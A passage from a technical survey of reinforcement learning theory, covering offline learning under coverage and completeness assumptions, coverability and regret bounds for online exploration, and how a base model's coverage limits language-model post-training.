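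Recorded episodes would solve this particular problem at once, since each one shows whether its first action led to $s_A$ or $s_B$. A longer construction removes this information. It repeats the middle layer about $H$ times and gives each middle state two actions. One keeps the next state in the same group, and the other costs 2 and moves to a random state from either group. The data policy picks each half the time, so the coverage coefficient is still at most 4. An episode reveals where its first action led only if the random move never occurs, which for $H=30$ happens in one episode in 67 million. The number of episodes required is at least of order

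$$\frac1{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

The example violates the assumption of Xie and colleagues that the function class contains every policy's values. A policy that always ends with $z$ has value 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$, so such a class would have to distinguish the two groups.

Linear classes avoid this problem for a similar reason. If the class contained the average of the two versions of the last step, that function's best value would be 0 at $s_A$ and 1 at $s_B$. Its Bellman update would then separate the groups, so completeness would require features that separate them too. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm for linear Bellman completeness whose output is at least as good as any well-covered policy, up to a small error. If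 completeness holds only approximately, the loss grows with the square root of the inherent Bellman error, and the paper's lower bound rules out the linear growth usual in other settings. For example, an inherent error of 0.0001 contributes 0.01 to the loss, before any other factors.

| What the class contains | What the data cover | Sample-efficient learning |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^\star$ and the update of every member | every policy | possible |
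| every policy's values and updates | one good policy | possible |
| $Q^\star$ and the update of every member, linear functions | one good policy | possible |
| $Q^\star$ and the update of every member, general functions | one good policy | impossible in the worst case |

### Estimation and decision

In the hidden-partition example, every function in the class is accurate to within $\Delta$ along the optimal policy, but the learner still cannot make a safe decision. Liu and colleagues therefore bound the loss by a sum of two terms, one for the difficulty of estimating values and one for the difficulty of deciding.

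The learner first builds a confidence set $\mathcal F_{\mathrm{conf}}$ for $Q^\star$. It then commonly acts greedily with respect to the function in the set with the lowest predicted return, but this can lead to a poor action. Suppose one function in the set gives actions $x$ and $y$ the values 1 and 0, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second function predicts the lower return, so the learner picks $y$ and loses 1 if the first function is correct. Picking $x$ would lose at most 0.02 under either function.

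Liu and colleagues look for the safer choice by considering every model $M$ whose optimal value function is in $\mathcal F_{\mathrm{conf}}$. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ in $M$, and $\pi_M$ the optimal policy there. Let $D_M(f)$ be the square of the total expected Bellman error of $f$ in $M$ along $\pi_M$. The learner chooses a probability distribution $\rho$ over policies that attains

$$G_\eta=\min_\rho\max_M\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathrm{conf}}}D_M(f)\Big\}$$

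for some $\eta>0$. The true model $M^\star$ is one of the models considered, so the expected loss is at most

$$G_\eta+\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathrm{conf}}}D_{M^\star}(f).$$

The first term is the decision difficulty and the second is the estimation error. The discrepancy $D_M$ is measured along the model's own optimal policy because the learner cannot collect data to test a model. A model gets a large deduction if some plausible value function has large Bellman errors along that policy. Good coverage would rule this out for the true model.

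Under Bellman completeness, a confidence set like GOLF's makes $\max_fD_{M^\star}(f)$ of order $CH^3\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. In the hidden-partition example this is small, but $D_M(f)$ is at most $\Delta^2$ for all four functions and every possible arrangement. Therefore $G_\eta$ is at least about $\tfrac12-\eta\Delta^2$. Making $G_\eta$ small requires $\eta$ of order $1/\Delta^2$, and the estimation term is then small only if $n$ is also at least of order $1/\Delta^2$.

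Two other assumptions can replace completeness in controlling the estimation error. One is that a function class contains the density ratio between the optimal policy and the data. The other is low Bellman rank, provided the data come in pairs of independent transitions from the same policy and cover the optimal policy's features. The product of the two errors observed in a pair is then an unbiased estimate of a squared average error. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either requirement on the data rules out polynomial sample complexity.

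### Conditions that make the decision easy

The simplest condition is a value gap. If the best action at every state beats the others by at least $\Delta$ under $Q^\star$, then

$$G_\eta\le\frac{H^2}{2\eta\Delta^2}+\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathrm{conf}}}D_{M^\star}(f).$$

With $\eta=\sqrt n$, the whole loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the learner does not need to know the gap. An earlier algorithm by Chen and Jiang (2022) required either knowledge of the gap or additional interaction with the environment for a similar guarantee.

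The gap helps only if the covered policy is optimal. Suppose the average reward for $u$ is always 0.1 higher than for $v$, whichever action leads to $W_B$, and the comparison policy reaches $W_B$ and then picks $z$. The data still cover this policy, and $Q^\star$ now has a constant gap, but the learner can no longer tell from the rewards which action leads to $W_B$, so it again has to guess. Under the assumptions of Xie and colleagues, however, the learner can compete with any covered policy.

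A second condition is regularisation towards a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At each step, the learner maximises the reward minus $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the values, so a small value error cannot switch it to a completely different action.

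This excludes the hidden-partition example. If the reference policy always ends with $z$, then $s_A$ and $s_B$ have different values and the class has to distinguish the groups. If the reference policy sometimes picks $x$ or $y$, the regularised optimum does too, and the data no longer cover that optimum.

Liu and colleagues show that the regularised loss is quadratic in the difference between the two policies, which gives a sample size of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. They compare this with an earlier bound of $1/\varepsilon^4$, but that bound is for the ordinary reward, without the penalty. For the ordinary reward, their analysis also gives $1/\varepsilon^4$, though without the earlier bound's dependence on the number of actions.

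Continuous actions usually leave no gap, since actions close to the best one are almost as good. For linear $Q^\star$ with weights $\theta^\star$, a curved decision boundary can take the place of the gap:

$$\big(\phi(s,\pi^\star(s))-\phi(s,a)\big)^\top\theta^\star\ge\kappa\,\big\|\phi(s,\pi^\star(s))-\phi(s,a)\big\|^{p}\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

with $\kappa>0$ and $p\ge1$. Any action that is nearly optimal must then have nearly the same features as the best one. If the feature vectors are the points of a unit sphere and $\theta^\star$ has length 1, the condition holds with $\kappa=\tfrac12$ and $p=2$. The theorem also assumes that, under every policy, actions with similar features have similar values. For $p=2$, $G_\eta$ contains a term of order $\eta^{-1/3}$. Balancing it against an estimation error of order $\eta/n$ gives $\eta=n^{3/4}$ and a loss of order $n^{-1/4}$, so this condition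 leads to a slower rate than a gap does.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the most widely used offline algorithms. Its theory had covered only the tabular case. Liu and colleagues analyse a version for general function classes, with KL regularisation, that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[V_f(s)-f(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f(s,a)-(\hat{\mathcal T}f)(s,a))^2\big].$$

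Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $V_f(s)$ is the best regularised value at $s$, and $\hat{\mathcal T}f$ is the least-squares fit in $\mathcal G$ to the labels $r+V_f(s')$. The first term is large if $f$ assigns higher values to other actions than to the recorded ones, and the second penalises large Bellman error.

The first term also lowers the predicted return. If the Bellman error is small, the average of $V_f(s_{h+1})$ over the data is about that of $f(s_h,a_h)-r_h$. Telescoping over an episode then gives

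$$V_f(s_1)\approx\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}[r_h]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}\big[V_f(s_h)-f(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The recorded rewards are fixed, so minimising the second sum means choosing the plausible function with the lowest predicted return. CQL therefore uses the form of pessimism that failed in the example with values 0.49 and 0.51. Regularisation makes this form safe by ruling out abrupt changes of policy.

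Assuming realizability, completeness and data whose state distributions are consistent from one step to the next, the regularised loss is at most of order

$$\frac{H^4}{\alpha^2}\Big(\frac{\lambda H^2\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}+\frac{HC}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt n$, this bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it grows steeply with the horizon. For $H=20$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=2$, even the best $\lambda$ guarantees a loss of at most 1 only after about $4\times10^{14}$ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem explains why the penalty works, but not CQL's performance on datasets of realistic size.

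## Coverage as a property of the environment

Fitted Q-iteration needs data that cover every policy. GOLF collects its own data and instead needs a limit on how often new policies can reach states where GOLF's predictions are wrong. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie and colleagues, connects the two requirements by showing that GOLF explores efficiently if a data distribution covering every policy exists, even though GOLF has no access to that distribution.

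### Coverability

Coverability is the best concentrability that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} .$$

The maximum is over the greedy policies of the candidate value functions. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

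The two expressions agree. If $\mu_h$ has a ratio of at most $C$, then $\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)\le C\mu_h(s,a)$ at every pair, and summing over the pairs shows that the second expression is at most $C$. When $\mu_h$ is proportional to $\max_\pi d_h^\pi$, its ratio equals the second expression.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between two rooms and reaches the intended one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It then sees one of a million equally likely camera images of that room and chooses between two actions. Under any policy, the probability of seeing a particular image and taking a particular action is at most $0.9\times10^{-6}$. Summing this bound over the four million image-action pairs gives 3.6. The corresponding sum at the first step is 2, so coverability is at most 3.6, and doubling the number of images would not change this bound.

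Coverability also stays the same if the images show something the robot can't influence, such as the weather. A policy can make the robot's position depend on the weather by basing its actions on it, but the highest probability of being in a certain position in certain weather is still the probability of that weather times the highest probability of reaching that position. The earlier bound, the number of hidden positions times the number of actions, therefore needs to count only what the learner can influence.

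### The regret theorem

Let the rewards sum to at most 1 per episode, and let $\mathcal F$ be a finite class that satisfies completeness. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, GOLF has

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,K\,\log(KH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\log K}.$$

The paper writes $T$ for the number of episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the bound is $H$ times larger. If we ignore constants and the other logarithms, the average regret for the robot with a million candidate functions falls to a tenth of the highest possible return after about 20,000 episodes. By then the robot has seen at most 1% of the images.

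In a one-step problem where the learner sees a random context before acting, coverability is at most the number of actions. The bound's rate is optimal for this problem, so its dependence on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, $K$ and $\log|\mathcal F|$ cannot be improved in general.

### Burn-in and extrapolation

Fix one step of the episode. Let $d^k$ be the distribution over state-action pairs under the policy of episode $k$, and let $D^k=\sum_{i<k}d^i$ be the expected number of earlier visits to each pair. Write $\mu$ for the covering distribution and $C$ for coverability, so that $d^k\le C\mu$ everywhere. Let $\delta^k$ be the Bellman error of the function GOLF chooses in episode $k$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$.

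Two bounds from the earlier analysis of GOLF still apply. Optimism bounds the regret from this step by $\sum_k\sum_{s,a}d^k\delta^k$. Completeness and the construction of the confidence set give $\sum_{s,a}D^k(\delta^k)^2\lesssim\beta$ in every episode, where $\beta$ is of order $\log|\mathcal F|$ up to other logarithms. It remains to handle the early episodes, where the ratio of $d^k$ to $D^k$ is unbounded.

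The proof therefore defines a burn-in phase for each pair $(s,a)$ that lasts while $D^k(s,a)<C\mu(s,a)$. The expected visits during this phase total at most $2C\mu(s,a)$, since the last burn-in episode adds at most $C\mu(s,a)$. Each visit adds at most 1 to the bound, and $\mu$ sums to 1, so burn-in adds at most $2C$ over all pairs and episodes. This holds even if some pairs never leave the phase.

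Burn-in depends on expected rather than actual visits. In the robot example, if a policy heads for the left room, one episode ends the burn-in for every pair of an image of that room and the action the policy would take on seeing it, even though the robot has seen only one of those images.

For pairs past burn-in, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_k\sum_{s,a}d^k\delta^k\le\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{s,a}\frac{(d^k)^2}{D^k}}\ \sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{s,a}D^k(\delta^k)^2},$$

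where the sums on the left and in the first root include only those pairs. The second root is the in-sample error, at most of order $\sqrt{\beta K}$. The first is the extrapolation error, which measures how far the new distributions depart from the old ones. After burn-in, $D^k$ is at least half of $D^k+C\mu$, and $d^k\le C\mu$, so for each pair

$$\sum_k\frac{(d^k)^2}{D^k}\le2C\mu\sum_k\frac{d^k}{D^k+C\mu}\le4C\mu\,\log(1+K).$$

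The last part of the proof is the elliptical potential lemma with a single number in place of the matrix. The bounds add up to $4C\log(1+K)$, with no dependence on the number of state-action pairs because each is weighted by $\mu$. The regret from one step of the episode is therefore of order $C+\sqrt{C\beta K\log K}$, and adding up the $H$ steps gives the theorem.

In the eluder argument, the function class determines how often functions that agree on past data can disagree on a new input. In the coverage argument, the environment limits how often a policy can reach new states, and the function class matters only through its size. Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability could replace completeness. Mhammedi and Foster (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can if the learner may return to states it has already seen.

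### What the Bellman eluder dimension misses

Suppose the learner sees ten coin flips and then says "even", "odd" or "pass". Passing gives a reward of $\tfrac34$, and the other two actions always give $\tfrac12$. There is one correct candidate and, for each of the 1,024 subsets of the coins, a false candidate that predicts a reward of 1 for correctly naming the parity of the heads in that subset and 0 for naming the other parity. Coverability is at most 3 because there are three actions and the learner does not influence the flips.

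If the learner acts on one false candidate, any other false candidate predicts 1 and 0 equally often. That candidate's average Bellman error is zero, so a method based on averages may have to try all 1,024. The Bellman eluder dimension for distributions induced by policies is correspondingly large. But every false candidate is wrong by $\tfrac12$ whenever the learner does not pass, so squared errors provide evidence against all of them at once.

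The version of the dimension for single state-action pairs is small in this example. This version also becomes large if, for each outcome of the flips, we add a candidate that is wrong only at that outcome, but coverability is still at most 3. The construction of Xie and colleagues has two steps and $d$ noise variables. Its coverability is at most 6, but its Bellman eluder dimension is at least $d-1$. In this construction, GOLF's regret grows only with $\sqrt{\log d}$, while OLIVE needs on the order of $d$ episodes.

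Using squared errors in the definition does not fully solve the problem, because a dimension measures how often an error exceeds a threshold but not by how much. Let $K$ be a million and the threshold just under 0.01. In one problem, 99 slot machines pay with probability 0.5 and one pays with probability 0.51. In another, the learner reaches a room with 100 buttons in one episode out of 100, and only one button gives a reward of 1. A wrong guess has an average error of 0.01 in both problems, and both dimensions are about 100. However, any algorithm's worst-case regret on the slot machines is of order $K^{2/3}=10{,}000$, while in the room with buttons, coverability is at most 2 and GOLF's regret is of order $\sqrt K=1{,}000$, ignoring logarithms.

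Xie and colleagues propose the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which takes the size of the errors into account:

$$\mathrm{SEC}=\max\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{d^k}[\delta^k]\big)^2}{\max\big\{1,\ \sum_{i<k}\mathbb E_{d^i}[(\delta^k)^2]\big\}} .$$

The maximum is over all steps, sequences of policies and sequences of Bellman errors from the class. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds GOLF's regret by order $H\sqrt{\mathrm{SEC}\cdot K\log|\mathcal F|}$, up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log K$, and also at most of order $(\varepsilon^2K+d_\varepsilon)\log K$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, where $d_\varepsilon$ is the Bellman eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$. The regret bound therefore applies both to problems with small $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and to problems with small Bellman eluder dimension.

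### Weaker coverage does not help exploration

In offline learning, data that cover one good policy can be enough when the function class contains every policy's value function and Bellman updates. Assuming that such data exist does not restrict the environment in the online setting, because the optimal policy's own distribution always covers that policy with a density ratio of 1.

The minimax method's weaker condition, which compares only squared Bellman errors, also fails online. It requires their sum over the steps, under any policy, to be at most $C$ times the sum under the data. Xie and colleagues give a counterexample in a binary tree where a single action at a single leaf pays 1. Each candidate gives the value 1 to one state-action pair per step and 0 to the rest. Every false candidate then has a Bellman error of size 1 somewhere on the optimal path, so data from that path satisfy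 the condition with $C\le H$. An online learner has no such data and must search the leaves. With $S$ states, it needs at least

$$\Omega\big(\min\{S,\,2^{\Omega(H)},\,2^{\Omega(C)}\}\big)$$

episodes. Coverability correctly identifies this problem as hard, since it is $2^H$ here, as in the earlier tree. The counterexample does rely on adding up errors across steps, and the paper leaves open whether requiring coverage at each step separately would be enough.

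Low coverability alone is not sufficient either. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a learner that has a class of policies but makes no assumption about value functions. It describes environments with constant coverability where such a learner needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples.

### Rewards only at the end

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the positive result to a learner that observes only the total reward of each episode. It needs a class of reward functions as well as a class of value functions, and completeness must hold for every candidate reward. If the log covering numbers are of order $d$ and the total reward is at most 1, the learner finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in order

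$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithms.

The algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together. It maximises the predicted return minus two losses, one for Bellman errors under the candidate reward and one for the difference between predicted and observed total rewards. Fitting the reward first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because a wrongly fitted reward may keep the learner in a region where no data would correct the mistake.

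When transitions are deterministic, the total reward of any episode equals $\sum_h[Q_h^\star(s_h,a_h)-V_{h+1}^\star(s_{h+1})]$. The learner can therefore compute a prediction of the total from each candidate value function alone, and needs neither a reward class nor completeness.

A simple reward function cannot substitute for low coverability. The paper gives a two-step problem with known transitions and rewards that are a generalised linear function of $d$ features. Order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner observes the reward at each step, but it needs $e^{\Omega(d)}$ episodes if it observes only the total reward. By the upper bound, either coverability or the size of the classes must be exponentially large in this problem.

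### Coverage by a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then often train it further with rewards. In this second stage, called post-training, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the response is the episode. The learner usually maximises the KL-regularised reward described earlier, with weight $\alpha$ and the base model as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If $\pi^\star_\alpha$ is the best policy for this objective, the base model's coverage coefficient is

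$$C_{\mathrm{base}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_\alpha^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

This is single-policy coverage by a distribution the learner can sample from, whereas coverability requires only that a good distribution exists. For rewards between 0 and 1, $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ is at most $e^{1/\alpha}$.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between its own responses, can fail because it has no incentive to explore. Even with only two possible responses, it can fail for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\alpha)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 for $\alpha=0.01$. The paper's algorithm, XPO, adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the base model. XPO needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\Pi$ is the policy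 class and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ now measures coverability over whole responses. This bound holds however poor the base model's coverage is.

The bound counts feedback and not computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately for policies with $d$ features. If $d$ is large enough, any algorithm that does not query rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses must draw at least order $\min\{C_{\mathrm{base}},e^{1/(2\alpha)}\}$ samples from the model. The number of reward queries need not depend on $C_{\mathrm{base}}$. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model but asks for rewards only when a pair's features differ in a direction it has not yet covered. Up to logarithms, it needs

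$$T_{\mathrm{reward}}\approx\frac{d^2}{\alpha\min\{\varepsilon,\alpha\}},\qquad T_{\mathrm{sample}}\approx\frac{C_{\mathrm{base}}}{\alpha^2}\,T_{\mathrm{reward}}^2 .$$

For $d=10$, $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C_{\mathrm{base}}=10{,}000$, this is 10,000 reward queries but $10^{14}$ samples, so the method is polynomial rather than practical.

With a reward only for an exactly correct answer, coverage governs the number of reward queries as well. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study responses of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, with one correct response per prompt and a margin $\gamma$ between correct and incorrect tokens. Let $q_\varepsilon$ be the $\varepsilon$-quantile, over prompts, of the base model's probability of the correct response. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes

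$$\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big(\min\Big\{\frac1{q_\varepsilon},\,k^N\Big\}+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

reward queries up to logarithms, and a lower bound nearly matches this. The result is compatible with SpannerSampling's because Foster and colleagues assume that reward differences are linear in the features, so a poor response gives information about others. Here a wrong response rules out only itself. If the learner can check each partial response, the worst case falls from $k^N$ to order $Nk$ queries, or from about a billion to 60 for $k=2$ and $N=30$.

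An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fits this account. It used fine-tuning to raise or lower a model's probability of producing a target string, then rewarded only that string. Models that started with too low a probability, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, never learned to produce the string. The test is narrow because it uses a single string, but it isolates the effect of coverage well.

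A maximum over all responses is a harsh measure, since one rare response can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the probability that the ratio is at least $N$, where $N$ is now the number of responses sampled per prompt:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\Big]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)} .$$

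Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. The measure determines how well sampling $N$ responses and keeping the best can work. The upper bound is often useless, because with a divergence of 2, it falls to 10% only when $N$ is over a billion. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to response length, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ did not. The paper proves that ordinary next-token training can improve coverage faster than it reduces the divergence.

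Coverage can also improve during post-training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse preference optimisation that draws each new batch from the current model in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Once a batch is larger than a threshold $C$ set by the initial coverage, the updated model covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative. This method needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total, while a learner restricted to the base model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 5 and 10,000. The first batch must still be larger than $C$, which can be exponentially large, so fresh sampling speeds up learning only after the base model has produced enough useful responses.
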